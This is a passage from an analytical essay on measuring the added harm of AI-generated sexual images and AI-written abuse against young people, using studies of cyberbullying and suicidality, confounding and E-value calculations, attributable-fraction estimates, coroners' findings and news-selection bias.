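The estimated effect falls by half between the first row and the last, even though every row uses the same children and the same answers. An analyst who relied on a study with only demographic controls would get an estimate of cyberbullying's harm twice as large as the one in the last row.

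These figures are for mild incidents. A child could answer yes after one mean message, so the average effect is weak evidence of how much harm a campaign of threats or a fake nude does.

### Distress as a cause and a result

The fall from 2.5 to 1.8 is the hardest to interpret. Suppose classmates pass round a humiliating picture of a girl, she becomes depressed, and the depression leads to suicidal thoughts. Comparing her with an equally depressed girl who wasn't bullied would show little difference in suicidal thoughts. Adjusting for psychopathology removes too much in her case, because it attributes her suicidal thoughts to the depression and ignores that the picture caused the depression.

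Suppose a boy is depressed for reasons unrelated to cyberbullying. He withdraws from his friends, which makes him an easy target, and he may remember an ambiguous message as a cruel one. Without an adjustment for depression, the estimated effect of cyberbullying would include suicidal thoughts that he would have had anyway.

*How to Stop Victims' Suffering?*, a study of an anti-bullying programme, cites a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of others) of 18 studies that followed pupils over time. The meta-analysis found that problems such as anxiety and depression come both before and after victimisation, in a "vicious cycle". So the true odds ratio could be above 1.8.

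It could also be below 1.8, because the adjustment may remove too little. Short questionnaires measure distress imperfectly, and two children with the same score can differ in ways that make one more likely both to be targeted and to think about suicide. The order of events is also unclear, because the ABCD children reported only whether they had ever been cyberbullied and whether they had ever been suicidal. In some cases the suicidal thoughts must have come first.

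### How strong a hidden confounder would have to be

Researchers cannot adjust for what they did not measure, but they can calculate how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to explain a result. Let *a* be how many times as common the confounder is among targets as among other children, and *b* how many times it multiplies the risk of suicidality. The largest false risk ratio that it can create is

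(a × b) / (a + b − 1)

The *E-value* is the answer when *a* and *b* are equal. For an observed risk ratio RR it is

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

Only 7.6% of the children reported suicidality, so the odds ratio of 1.8 is close enough to a risk ratio to use here. The E-value is 1.8 + √(1.8 × 0.8), or 3.0. To explain the whole association, a factor that Arnon and colleagues did not measure would have to be three times as common among targets and triple the risk of suicidality, beyond the factors they adjusted for. If it were only twice as common among targets, it would have to multiply the risk by nine.

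The formula gives the largest possible bias, so even a confounder that meets both conditions would usually create less. The bias reaches that maximum only if every target and a third of the other children have the characteristic. If 30% of targets and 10% of the others had the characteristic, and it tripled the risk, the false risk ratio would be only 1.3. To create a ratio of 1.8, the characteristic would have to raise the risk almost eightfold.

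The confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 1.4 to 2.4, and the E-value for its lower end is about 2.1. A moderately strong confounder could therefore make the result compatible with no effect.

Another way to judge the figure is to compare it with the effect of adjusting for the measured characteristics. Adjusting for family conflict, supervision, school, life events and discrimination together reduced the odds ratio from 4.2 to 2.5, a factor of about 1.7. Unmeasured characteristics would have to matter slightly more than all of these combined to explain away the remaining 1.8. That seems unlikely for any single characteristic, but less so for several together, such as genetic vulnerability, abuse at home and earlier suicidal thoughts.

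The E-value also applies only to confounding, so it does not help if the suicidal thoughts came first and attracted the bullying, or if adjusting for psychopathology removed part of the real effect.

### What larger and longer studies add

*Self-Harm, Suicidal Behaviours, and Cyberbullying in Children and Young People* (John, Glendenning and colleagues, 2018) combined the results of 26 independent studies covering 156,384 people under 25. The odds ratios for victims of cyberbullying were 2.10 for suicidal behaviours, 2.15 for suicidal thoughts, 2.35 for self-harm and 2.57 for suicide attempts. None of the studies measured deaths by suicide.

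Pooling studies reduces random error but not confounding, which affects all the studies in much the same way. Of the 33 articles in the review, 28 reported surveys that measured everything at one point in time, and only one reported a cohort study. The pooled figures are therefore no closer to the true effect than the ABCD result, even though they draw on 15 times as many people.

Odds ratios are more useful for comparing online bullying with bullying in general. *From Exposure to Psychological Harm* gives pooled odds ratios of 2.23 for suicidal thoughts and 2.55 for attempts among victims of bullying by any means, almost the same as the figures for cyberbullying. If the confounding is also similar, the medium makes little difference on average. That is some reason to start from a *k* near 1 for AI-written insults that replace ones people would have written themselves.

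In *Cyberbullying, mental health, and substance use experimentation among early adolescents*, Nagata, Shim and colleagues (2025) followed 9,799 of the ABCD children for a further year to establish the order of events. Children who had reported cyberbullying had 2.62 times the odds of suicidal thoughts or behaviour a year later (95% confidence interval 1.73 to 3.98), after adjustment for suicidality at the start.

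The two analyses adjusted for different things, which may explain why the stronger design produced a figure larger than 1.8 in the same cohort. Nagata and colleagues adjusted for the children's earlier suicidality and demographic characteristics, but not for family conflict, negative life events or bullying at school. A child with violent parents could have become a target one year and suicidal the next without either causing the other.

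Their other results also suggest some confounding. Victims of cyberbullying had 4.65 times the odds of having tried cannabis a year later and 3.37 times the odds of having tried nicotine. Bullying may lead some children to try cannabis, but it would be surprising if it affected cannabis use more than suicidality. A more likely explanation for part of the link is that 12-year-olds with little supervision or older friends are more exposed to both cannabis and online abuse.

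The effects on symptoms were much smaller. Victims' scores for depressive problems were 0.61 points higher a year later, about a tenth of a standard deviation, and there was no significant difference in anxiety. Parents or other caregivers rated these symptoms and may have missed much of the distress. The children themselves reported both the cyberbullying and the suicidality. Some children may be more willing than others to disclose bad experiences of every kind, which would inflate the link between the two.

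A Dutch study found a weaker link between cyberbullying and later harm. *Cyber and Traditional Bullying Victimization as a Risk Factor for Mental Health* (Bannink, Broeren and colleagues, 2014) followed 3,181 pupils in and around Rotterdam for two years from the age of about 12, and adjusted cyberbullying and bullying at school for each other. The odds ratio between cyberbullying and later suicidal thoughts was 1.74, but adjusting for earlier suicidal thoughts reduced it to 1.22, which was not significantly different from 1. For bullying at school, the same adjustment reduced the odds ratio from 1.95 to 1.56, which was still significant. Cyberbullying predicted later mental health problems among girls, with an odds ratio of 2.38, but not among boys.

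This is weak evidence that cyberbullying is harmless. Only about 165 of the pupils were cyberbullied, so the interval around 1.22 runs from 0.80 to 1.87 and includes the ABCD estimate. The study also lost 62% of its original participants, mostly because schools dropped out, and those it lost had more mental health problems and more suicidal thoughts. Some victims may also have become suicidal because of the bullying before the study began, in which case adjusting for their earlier suicidal thoughts removed a real effect.

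### Twins and other natural comparisons

Identical twins allow a stricter comparison because they share their genes and usually their home. If only one twin is bullied, neither genes nor parents can explain a later difference in distress between them. *Concurrent and Longitudinal Contribution of Exposure to Bullying in Childhood* (Singham, Viding and colleagues, 2017) used a twin design because existing vulnerabilities could otherwise produce a link between bullying and poor mental health even if bullying had no effect. If victims scored six points worse than unrelated pupils but only three points worse than their unbullied twins, shared genes and upbringing would account for half of the association.

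*The persistent and pervasive impact of being bullied in childhood and adolescence* reviews three studies that compare twins. In the E-Risk cohort, twins who had been bullied by age 7 had more emotional problems at 10 than their co-twins, even after the researchers adjusted for problems at age 5. In a larger cohort, differences in bullying between twins predicted differences in anxiety over the next two years, but no longer did after five. A study in Virginia, however, found effects that lasted into young adulthood.

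Twin comparisons can also understate harm. A girl whose twin is the target of a hate campaign may become distressed herself, which narrows the gap between them. Twins may also differ before the bullying starts, for example if one is already ill or anxious, so the adjustment for earlier problems matters.

Other quasi-experiments (studies that approximate random allocation without using it) provide similar evidence. *Gender-sensitive school environment and bullying victimization among adolescent girls*, a study in Nepal, cites a meta-analysis of such work from the Americas, Britain, Ghana, Korea and Italy. The meta-analysis found that bullying worsened pupils' symptoms and school results in the short term, but the effects appeared to diminish later. *Longitudinal Evidence on Peer Victimisation and Persistent Mental Health Outcomes in Youth*, a review of 24 studies that followed young people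 over time, found lasting links between victimisation and poor mental health, but also several null or weakened results.

Bullying therefore causes at least some of the distress that victims report. The twin results concern emotional problems and anxiety after bullying in general, so we can't use them to calculate how much to reduce the ABCD odds ratio for suicidality. But they show that the measured harm depends on how long after the bullying researchers measure it. If researchers questioned victims of fakes after three months and victims of rumours after three years, they would find a high *k* even if fakes and rumours did equal damage.

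### Harm to pupils who are already victims

In their English survey, Wolke and colleagues distinguished direct bullying at school, such as hitting and name-calling, from relational bullying, such as spreading rumours. For each kind, their results can be used to compare pupils who were also bullied online with pupils who were not. The figures below are differences from pupils who were not victims, in points on a 40-point scale of emotional and behavioural difficulties, adjusted for family and school characteristics.

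| Bullying at school | Without online bullying | With online bullying | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Direct only | 4.0 | 4.6 | 0.6 |
| Relational only | 3.0 | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| Both | 6.0 | 7.5 | 1.6 |

Pupils who experienced all three kinds fared worst, but online bullying was associated with a smaller increase in difficulties among pupils who were already victims at school. A fake nude may therefore do less additional harm to a pupil who has been bullied for years than to one who had not been bullied before, even though the first pupil ends up worse off. If so, the average harm of AI-involved incidents depends partly on the share that involve new targets.

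This finding is only suggestive, because three of the four groups with online bullying had 24 to 31 pupils each, and Wolke and colleagues measured everything at the same time. A scale of general difficulties may also be too coarse to detect the effect of one more humiliation on a pupil who is already miserable.

### Choosing what to compare with a fake

To estimate *k*, an analyst divides the harm measured in victims of AI fakes by the harm measured in victims of comparable incidents without AI. Confounding cancels out if it inflates both measurements by the same proportion, but pulls *k* towards 1 if it adds the same amount to both. Suppose a fake raises a victim's distress by six points and a comparable incident without AI raises it by four, so *k* is 1.5. If both groups of victims were already four points more distressed than other pupils, a naive comparison with those pupils would give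 differences of 10 and 8 points, and *k* would appear to be 1.25.

Confounding can even reverse the result. Ordinary bullies tend to choose isolated pupils, but a "nudify" app user might choose a popular girl. If the victims of ordinary bullying were four points more distressed to begin with and the app's victims were not, the naive comparison finds 6 points for the app and 8 for ordinary bullying, and *k* appears to be 0.75.

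The value also depends on what counts as comparable. In the next table, where all the numbers are invented, a convincing fake nude does five units of harm.

| Incident without AI | Harm | *k* for the fake |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual rumour | 2 | 2.5 |
| Crude photo edit | 4 | 1.25 |
| Leaked real nude | 6 | 0.83 |

Any of these can be the right comparison, but *f* must use the same unit. Suppose 60% of the makers of fakes would otherwise have spread a rumour. If the unit is a rumour, each fake adds 2.5 − 0.6 = 1.9 rumours' worth of harm, or 3.8 units. If the unit is a leaked nude, each fake counts as 0.83 leaks and each rumour as a third of a leak, so the deduction falls from 0.6 to 0.2. Each fake then adds 0.83 − 0.2 = 0.63 leaks' worth of harm, which is again 3.8 units. Subtracting the full 0.6 from 0.83 would give 0.23 and miss nearly two-thirds of the marginal harm.

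### What victims of fake and real images report

In the survey that Henry and her colleagues published in November 2026, almost 87% of victims of AI-generated sexual images reported at least one effect on their lives, such as their health, relationships, work or finances, according to Xinhua. Women were more likely than men to report fear for their safety and effects on their mental and physical health.

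The ten-country survey of 2023 covered image-based abuse of all kinds, including real photographs taken, stolen or shared without consent. Umbach, Henry and Beard (2025), in *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization*, found that 61.4% of victims reported at least one harm from their most significant experience and 33.4% reported harm to their mental health. Women were 1.69 times as likely as men to report mental health harm.

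The ratio of 87 to 61.4, about 1.4, is not an estimate of *k*. The surveys recruited from different panels in different countries and may have offered different lists of effects. The 2023 questionnaire had no option for "no impact", and of the 274 people whose written answers the researchers coded, about three-quarters used the "other" box to say that the abuse had not affected them. In both figures, a victim who was briefly upset counts the same as one who left her job. Since a share cannot exceed 100%, the ratio could not have been higher than about 1.6, however much worse the fakes were.

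The surveys also differ in their mix of male and female victims. Men and women were about equally likely to be victims in 2023, whereas men made up almost three-quarters of the victims in the later survey if its sample was evenly split between the sexes. If the 2023 victims had included that share of men, with the same rates of harm for each sex, about 29% of them would have reported harm to their mental health instead of 33%. The difference in mix would therefore make fakes look less harmful than they are. But some of the men's reports may be mistaken, and respondents who falsely say they were victims may also say yes to every effect. A fair comparison would treat men and women separately and exclude careless respondents.

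The 2023 survey could provide a much better estimate, because it asked the same people in the same way about both real and altered images. Umbach and colleagues reported the harms by sex and sexual orientation but did not separate fake images from real ones. If 400 of the 3,189 victims had named a fake as their most significant experience, comparing them with the rest would measure the difference in mental health harm to within about five percentage points. That would be enough to detect a *k* of 1.2 on this measure, though nudify apps were less common at the time of the survey.

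Cubitt and colleagues also surveyed victims of both kinds in 2026, but only about 31 respondents had experienced image sharing that involved AI. With so few, even if they had answered detailed questions about distress, chance alone could have shifted the measured difference between them and other victims by 20 points in either direction.

No published study appears to determine *k* for fake sexual images. *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse* (Flynn et al., 2025) describes a "dearth of research" on how this abuse affects its victims, let alone how the effects compare with those of real images.

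### How people judge AI-written abuse

For text there is one direct comparison, though not among victims. *AI can be cyberbullying perpetrators* (Pei, Wang and Chua, 2025) asked 363 American adults to imagine coming across two abusive messages on social media. A person had written one, and Meta's language model Llama 2 had written the other in imitation of a real message. The participants did not know at first who or what had written each. One group saw sexist messages, one racist messages and one general abuse.

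Only the group that saw general abuse judged the AI-written messages clearly worse. In this group, 76% felt uncomfortable with the AI-written message, compared with 61% for the human-written one, and 79% called the AI-written message severe, compared with 57% for the human-written one. Most said they would report the AI-written message, but 41% said they would ignore the human-written one. The difference was not significant for racist messages, and the small difference for sexist messages could have been due to chance.

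The result for general abuse may reflect the choice of human messages. These came from a collection of posts that combined abusive, offensive and aggressive language, so some may have been little more than swearing. A model told to write cyberbullying in the same style could easily produce more targeted insults. The comparison would then show only that targeted insults are worse than rude posts, regardless of whether a person or a model wrote them.

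The sample was also unusual. The researchers excluded more than half of the 794 people who completed the survey for failing an attention check or giving irrelevant answers, and most of those who remained were men. More importantly, none of the participants was the target of the messages. The harm of a real message depends on who sent it, what the sender knows about the victim and how many messages came before it. Pei and colleagues did find that participants usually attributed the AI-written messages to people, including 90 out of 105 in the group that saw general abuse. This supports the assumption that a victim would usually react to AI-written abuse as if a person had written it, so *k* for a single message is probably near 1.

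### Reasons for a higher or lower ratio

Realism is the most obvious reason an AI-involved incident might be worse than an older one. A convincing fake can persuade an employer or parent who would have dismissed a clumsy edit. Its maker can also choose what it shows, so it may depict acts more degrading than anything in a real photograph of the victim. But crude pictures can start rumours too, as happened to the Australian girl whose picture went round a school bus, so realism may add less harm than it seems to.

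An incident can be worse when a harasser produces many pictures or sends messages all night. The analyst then has to decide whether to count fifty pictures, for example, as one incident with a high *k* or as fifty incidents in *A*. Counting them both ways would exaggerate the harm.

Harassers no longer need a real intimate photo, and this change requires the same care. It mostly adds new victims, who are already counted in *A* and *f*. It affects *k* only if it makes each incident worse, for example because the victim knows that deleting her photographs or avoiding a former boyfriend will not prevent another fake. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) mentions a further group, survivors of earlier abuse whom offenders victimise again by making new images of them. A fake may be worse for these survivors than for other people because it recalls a real crime.

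Deniability is the main reason to expect a *k* below 1 when the comparison is a leaked photograph. A victim can truthfully say the picture is not of her body. Friends who believe her may treat her as the victim of a forgery rather than blame her for taking the photo. Deniability helps less when the audience does not care whether the picture is real, or when the victim has to show it to a teacher to prove it is fake.

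Betrayal may matter as much. In the ten-country survey, nearly half of the perpetrators were current or former partners, and when victims described further harms in their own words, they most often mentioned mistrust of others. A stranger's fake, made from a public profile picture, frightens the victim but doesn't break her trust the way a close friend's does.

Many fakes also remain private. Several victims in the ten-country survey said they had suffered no harm because nobody else had seen the images. Fakes that victims never discover lower the average too, if *A* includes them. If *A* comes from a survey of victims, who by definition know about the abuse, *k* should also come from people who know about it.

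A convincing fake is probably more harmful on average than a rumour or a crude edit, though nobody has measured by how much. It could be more or less harmful than the leak of a real photograph, so an analyst should calculate the marginal harm with values of *k* both above and below 1.

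## Attributing suicides to a medium or tool

The harm ratio, *k*, is an average, so it reveals little about the rarest and worst outcome of harassment, the death of a victim by suicide. After such a death people usually ask whether the abuse caused it. An estimate of marginal harm needs answers to three narrower questions:

- Did the abuse contribute to the death?
- Did the medium matter? Abuse that reaches a victim's phone at night, or follows her to a new school, may do more damage than the same abuse in a corridor.
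- Would the death have occurred if the abuser had used another tool?

Suppose a pupil dies by suicide some weeks after classmates passed round a fake nude of her. Her messages to a friend may show how much the picture distressed her, and the number of people who received it may suggest that the medium mattered, but neither shows what the maker would have done without an AI tool. He might have spread a rumour that distressed her as much, or lost interest. Other things in her life almost certainly mattered too. "There is no single cause of suicide", as the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) put it in *Differences in Suicide Rates, by Race and Ethnicity and Age Group*.

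Anyone thinking about suicide can call or text 988 in the US, or call Samaritans on 116 123 in the UK and Ireland, at any hour.

### Thoughts, attempts and deaths

Suicides are so rare that most studies measure suicidal thoughts or attempts instead. Arnon and colleagues studied 10,414 American children, of whom 785 reported suicidal thoughts and 152 reported an attempt. In 2024 about 2.3 in every 100,000 Americans aged 10 to 14 died by suicide, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Girls' suicide rate among ages 10 to 14 soars, study finds*. At that rate, a group of 10,414 children would have roughly one suicide every four years, which is far too few to measure an effect.

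Suicidal thoughts and attempts are poor substitutes for suicide deaths as a measure because the two are common in different groups. The male suicide rate in 2024 was nearly four times the female rate, according to the CDC's *Suicide Data and Statistics*, but girls generally report more suicidal thoughts and attempts than boys. Abuse aimed mainly at girls could therefore cause a large rise in suicidal thoughts and a much smaller one in deaths. Among 10- to 14-year-olds, however, the girls' suicide rate had almost reached the boys' rate by 2024.

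Many young people who die by suicide have no known history of suicidal behaviour. *Non-suicidal self-injury and other key predictors of suicide deaths* (Wong, Odd and colleagues, 2026) examined the records of 240 people under 18 who died by suicide in England between April 2019 and March 2021. About 71% died on their first known attempt, and 27% had no recorded suicidal thoughts, attempts or self-injury. Wong and colleagues warn that findings about adolescents who survive an attempt may not apply to those who die on their first.

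The strength of the link between cyberbullying and suicidality depends on the outcome, even within one study. The counts that Arnon and colleagues published give unadjusted odds ratios of about 4.5 for suicidal thoughts and 6.2 for attempts. The ratio for deaths could be higher still, or close to 1, and none of the studies that John and colleagues reviewed can settle this. The closest is a comparison of 24 European countries that linked cyberbullying to "unnatural" child deaths, a category that also includes accidents and assaults. The following calculation therefore assumes that an odds ratio for suicidality also applies to deaths.

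### Expected deaths among a million adolescents

In the US, 6.3 in every 100,000 people aged 10 to 19 died by suicide each year between 2021 and 2024, according to the Children's Safety Network's *Suicide Death Rates Among Adolescents Aged 10-19, 2021-2024* (2026).

If 1.7% of the million have been victims of image abuse involving AI, as in the 2026 Australian survey, there are 17,000 victims. Even if the abuse had no effect on suicide, about one of them would die by suicide each year (17,000 × 6.3 / 100,000 = 1.07). In a country with 40 million adolescents, there would be more than 40 such deaths a year, and a grieving family or a reporter could attribute each one to the abuse.

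The *population attributable fraction* (PAF) is the share of all deaths in a population that would not have occurred without some exposure, such as abuse:

PAF = p × (RR − 1) / (1 + p × (RR − 1))

Here *p* is the share of the population exposed to the abuse, and *RR*, the relative risk, is the victims' risk of death divided by the risk they would have had without the abuse. If everyone else's risk is set to 1, the population's average risk is 1 + *p* × (*RR* − 1), and the part that comes from the abuse is *p* × (*RR* − 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the fraction.

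The table applies the formula to the million adolescents, with total deaths fixed at 63. The relative risks of 1.8 and 4.2 are the odds ratios for suicidality among cyberbullied American children. The 1.8 is adjusted for differences in the children's families, schools and mental health, and the 4.2 is unadjusted.

| Relative risk | Deaths among victims | Deaths attributable to the abuse | PAF |
|---|---|---|---|
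| 1 (no effect) | 1.1 | 0 | 0% |
| 1.8 | 1.9 | 0.8 | 1.3% |
| 4.2 | 4.3 | 3.3 | 5.2% |

Chance alone moves the yearly total by much more than this. If the deaths are independent, the typical variation is the square root of the expected number, or about 8, so totals of 55 and 71 would both be unremarkable. For the attributable deaths to reach twice the chance variation, the population would have to include about 350 million adolescents at a relative risk of 1.8, or about 24 million at 4.2.

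A large country has enough adolescents for the stronger effect to be detectable, but its suicide rate also changes for other reasons. Among Americans aged 10 to 24, the rate rose by 62% between 2007 and 2021, an average of 3.5% a year, and then fell. A PAF of 1.3% is less than half that average yearly change. So neither a rise nor a fall in adolescent suicides after the arrival of nudify apps would show whether the apps caused deaths.

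The calculation also depends on which group's base rate it uses. A million adolescents would have 29 suicides a year at the Massachusetts rate and 207 at the Montana rate. Age matters too, because victims of image abuse are mostly in their later teens. If the US has about as many 10- to 14-year-olds as 15- to 19-year-olds, a rate of 2.3 per 100,000 in the younger group implies about 10 per 100,000 in the older one. At that rate, nearly two of 17,000 victims aged 15 to 19 would die by suicide each year even if the abuse had no effect.

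The formula also assumes that the added risk lasts. If it fades within a year, *p* should include only people abused in the past year, which would reduce the number of attributable deaths.

The 0.8 deaths in the table are those attributable to the abuse, not to the AI tool. If 60% of the victims would have suffered something equally dangerous without the tool, the tool accounts for about 0.3 of those deaths.

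### The dispute over *13 Reasons Why*

The effect of a sudden event with a huge audience should be easier to detect in suicide statistics than that of the gradual spread of AI tools. At the end of March 2017, Netflix released the first season of *13 Reasons Why*, a drama about a 17-year-old girl who dies by suicide and the classmates she blames. Researchers analysed the same monthly suicide figures for Americans aged 10 to 17 and reached opposing conclusions about its effect.

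Jeffrey Bridge, an American suicide researcher, and his colleagues used suicide rates since January 2013 to forecast the rate from April 2017 without the series. The actual rate was higher than the forecast, but only among boys, and the researchers attributed additional deaths over the rest of the year to the series.

Romer (2020), in *Reanalysis of the Bridge et al. study of suicide*, used a different method, a curve, to remove the long-term trend from the data. Romer also found a significant rise among boys in April, but the rate had risen just as much in March, before the release, and showed no significant increase over the three months after it. Among girls, the expected audience for a story about a girl, the rate rose slightly in April, which could easily have been chance.

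The disagreement about the rest of the year depends largely on the shape of the trend. Suppose that deaths over four successive years were 100, 102, 106 and 112. A straight line predicts 115 for the fifth year, while a curve that continues the pattern predicts 120. If 121 people die, an analyst who used the line finds six additional deaths and one who used the curve finds one. The suicide rate among young American men rose by 20% from 2016 to 2017, so an analyst whose forecast missed an accelerating trend would have attributed some of that rise to the series.

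Bridge, Greenhouse and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Comment*, replied that their models did account for the trend, and for seasonal variation, which Romer had ignored. They stressed that Romer had reproduced their main result for April. Netflix had shown trailers throughout March, which could explain the early rise, and the series also includes a boy's suicide attempt. A second team had independently found an increase in both sexes among people aged 10 to 19.

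In *Reanalysis of the effects of "13 Reasons Why"* (2020), Romer answered that the forecasting method could extend a trend only in a straight line. He also cited evidence against an effect of the trailers: Twitter discussion of the series rose sharply in April, and neither Google searches about suicide nor conversations on a crisis line had changed noticeably before the release. Bridge and colleagues had themselves expected girls to be the most affected.

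Romer's point about March is the strongest in the exchange, because trailers would have to be about as dangerous as the series to explain the rise that month. His argument about girls is weaker, because boys account for most suicides at this age, which makes an effect easier to detect among them. The rise among boys in April was probably real, but its cause is still uncertain.

*Systematic review and meta-analyses of suicidal outcomes following fictional portrayals of suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Kirchner and colleagues, 2021) later pooled a US study and a Canadian one, allowing separately for the month of promotion, and estimated that suicides among young people were 18% higher after the release (95% confidence interval 9% to 27%). Two of the review's authors had led those studies, and the review found signs that studies that found no effect had gone unpublished. *Towards the Influence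 of Media on Suicidality*, another review of research on the series, notes that articles repeatedly cite the same few original studies. If researchers cannot agree whether an event with a known date raised suicides by 18%, monthly totals will not reveal a 1.3% effect from tools that spread over several years.

### Records of individual deaths

A *case series* avoids the problem of detecting small changes in large totals by examining every death of a certain kind. In *Online harms?*, Rodway, Tham and colleagues (2023) identified all 595 people aged 10 to 19 who died by suicide in the UK from 2014 to 2016, and obtained official records, mostly from inquests, for 544 of them.

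The records mentioned online bullying in 29 cases (5%), and in 18 of these it had happened in the last three months of the person's life. Girls were nearly three times as likely as boys to have a record of online bullying. Sixteen of the 29 had also been bullied face to face, leaving 13 (2% of the total) with online bullying alone. A companion paper, *Children and young people who die by suicide*, lists other stresses in the records, including mental illness in the family, abuse, bereavement, exams and physical illness.

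These figures show that suicides after online bullying occurred before generative models were available, so the baseline must include some. They do not show how many of the deaths the bullying caused, and Rodway and colleagues write that their findings "cannot be linked causally to suicide". The study had no comparison group, and survey figures are a poor substitute. Across the surveys that John and colleagues reviewed, 12.6% of young people had experienced cyberbullying, compared with the 5% in this study. The 5% is surely lower because everyone surveyed was asked about bullying, while an inquest record includes it only if a witness thought to mention it, and not because online bullying protects people from suicide. Where the records did not mention online experiences, as for 352 of the 544 deaths, Rodway and colleagues had to treat those experiences as absent or irrelevant.

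A case series can still supply one part of an estimate. If *c* is the share of people who died who had the exposure, then

PAF = c × (RR − 1) / RR

This version works better than the earlier one when the relative risk has been adjusted for confounding. With *c* at 5.3% and a relative risk of 1.8, the PAF is 2.4%, or about five of the 198 deaths a year. The relative risk still has to come from another study, and the PAF will be too low if the records missed many victims.

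For comparison, Wong and colleagues matched each of their 240 cases with a child of the same age and sex who had died unexpectedly of another cause. Bullying of any kind appeared in the records of 16 of the children who died by suicide and fewer than five of the others. The odds ratio was 16, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.1 to 121. After adjustment for all the other factors, it was 202, with an interval from 3.6 to 11,371. Wong and colleagues call such estimates unstable, and 202 is too unreliable to use in a formula, because one or two more children with a record of bullying in the comparison group would have changed the ratio drastically.

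Wong and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison may also exaggerate the link, because investigators have more reason to ask about bullying after a suicide than after a road accident, even though all the deaths went through the same official process. They also recorded that social media had played a part in 27 of the suicides. In 21 of those it was a trigger of distress, a category that could include harassment but also a quarrel or a break-up.

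### What a coroner can find

In England and Wales, a coroner investigates unexplained and unnatural deaths, usually at a public hearing called an inquest. *Conclusions*, the Chief Coroner's guidance for coroners, treats an act or omission as a cause if it probably contributed to the death in a more than minimal way. A death can have several such causes, and none of them has to be sufficient on its own.

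The best-known inquest to consider an online medium concerned Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London who died in November 2017. The coroner, Andrew Walker, found that she had a depressive illness and had viewed a great deal of material about self-harm and suicide. Algorithms had selected some of it and shown it to her without her asking. He concluded that this material had probably harmed her mental health and contributed to her death "in a more than minimal way", according to the full text in The Independent's *Molly Russell inquest* (2022). Two weeks later he sent a formal report on preventing future deaths, *Molly Russell* (Walker, 2022), to the government, Pinterest, Meta, Snap and Twitter. The BBC's *Molly Russell* reported six recommendations, including separate platforms for adults and children.

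The material was not harassment, so the case does not belong in *A*. It does show how an inquest can connect a medium with a death, since the finding covered how the platforms delivered the material as well as its content. But Walker did not have to decide whether the death would still have happened if she had found similar material another way, and an estimate of marginal harm depends on that answer.

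A researcher who searched only for formal conclusions of suicide would miss Molly Russell's death. Walker said it would not be "safe" to give suicide as his conclusion (Evans, 2022, *Molly Russell died from 'negative effects of online content', coroner concludes*). He recorded instead that she died from an act of self-harm while suffering from depression and the effects of online content. Rodway and colleagues avoided this problem by including deaths of undetermined intent.

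No statistical analysis could have detected the contribution that Walker found. If one of 63 deaths would not have happened without abuse, the total without it would be 62, and either number is within normal variation. A coroner can read the person's messages, establish when events occurred, and hear from family, friends and doctors. This evidence can justify a finding about one person even when the effect on the population is too small to measure.

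The reverse inference, from a population to one person, is less secure. With a relative risk of 4.2, about three-quarters of the deaths among victims are attributable to the abuse, but that share alone may not show that abuse probably caused a particular victim's death. The High Court rejected this kind of inference from statistics alone in 2019, in a case about a man who died of a cardiac arrest after delays in sending an ambulance. UK Human Rights Blog's *Coronial Causation* (2019) explains that even a survival rate above 50% is unlikely to be enough without evidence about the individual, because "being a figure in a statistic does not of itself prove causation". In that case, a medical expert had considered the man's own circumstances before concluding that he would probably have survived with prompt treatment, so the coroner should have let the jury consider whether the delay contributed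 to his death.

A coroner can find that abuse contributed to a suicide even if the relative risk of suicide among victims is 1.8. At that level, under half of victims' suicides are attributable to the abuse, but the evidence in a particular case may show that the death was one of them. Abuse may also have contributed to a death that would have occurred without it.

Coroners' findings therefore cannot simply be added up. If ten inquests each find that abuse, depression and bereavement contributed, there are thirty contributions but only ten deaths. Coroners also hear only about people who died, not the many who survived similar abuse, so even a hundred such findings would not show how much the abuse raises the risk of suicide.

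### Extortion with AI-made images

Elijah Heacock, a 16-year-old from Glasgow, Kentucky, died by suicide on 28 February 2025. Investigators were looking into possible extortion, according to ABC News' *Death of Kentucky teen sparks investigation into possible sextortion scheme* (Forrester, 2025) and WKYU's *There's never enough money that can be sent for this to stop* (2025). His parents had found messages on his phone. Somebody had sent him an AI-generated nude image of himself and demanded money to keep it from his family and friends, according to CBS News' *A teen died after being blackmailed with A.I.-generated nudes*.

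His death shortly after receiving the threat is strong evidence that the extortion contributed to it. His father said he had not been depressed or sad, though families cannot always know this. More than a quarter of the young people Wong and colleagues studied also had no recorded warning signs. The medium also mattered because it let an extortionist reach him at home and threaten to send the image to everyone he knew.

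It is much harder to tell what would have happened without AI. Extortionists used to need a real intimate image, which they often obtained by posing as a potential girlfriend. If this boy would never have sent one, the AI tool may have been essential to the crime. If he might have, or if the extortionist would have threatened him with a crudely edited image, he could have been extorted without AI. Nothing in the news reports indicates which is true.

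Other deaths show only that extortion can be deadly without AI. CBS News cites an FBI estimate that at least 20 young people have died by suicide because of sextortion since 2021. The estimate does not separate real images from fake ones, and it begins before convincing image generators became widely available. It is also a minimum, because a death is counted only if somebody finds the messages and recognises what they mean.

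The same article mentions more than 500,000 reports of sextortion against minors in a single year. Dividing the known deaths per year by the number of reports gives a rate of about 1 per 100,000, well below the ordinary suicide rate for adolescents. This rate probably understates the risk to victims, because one victim can be the subject of several reports and many deaths after extortion probably never reach the FBI's list.

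### How news selection distorts the record

People who want to count deaths linked to AI usually begin with news stories. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, has an entry on Elijah Heacock that draws on reports from CBS News and the Courier-Journal, a Kentucky newspaper. Such a database helps researchers find cases, but it can include only those that someone has noticed and published.

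Journalists look for what is new, and in 2025 a death after extortion with an AI-made image was newer than one after extortion with a real photograph. Suppose 100 young people die after extortion, 90 after threats involving real images and 10 after threats involving fakes. If reporters cover 10% of the first group and 80% of the second, they publish nine stories about real images and eight about fakes. A reader would conclude that AI plays a part in almost half of these deaths, when the true share is 10%.

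Which deaths get covered also depends on whether parents find the messages, make sense of them and are willing to speak in public. A death after months of insults at school, with no single message to show a reporter, is less likely to become a story. The coverage therefore favours cases with a clear sequence of events, which makes the link between abuse and suicide look simpler than it usually is.

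Statistics reported alongside a case can also mislead. CBS News included in its account a count of more than 100,000 AI-linked reports to NCMEC that year. But most reports in this category in the first half of 2025 came from Amazon's scans of training data and involved no AI-generated abuse images.

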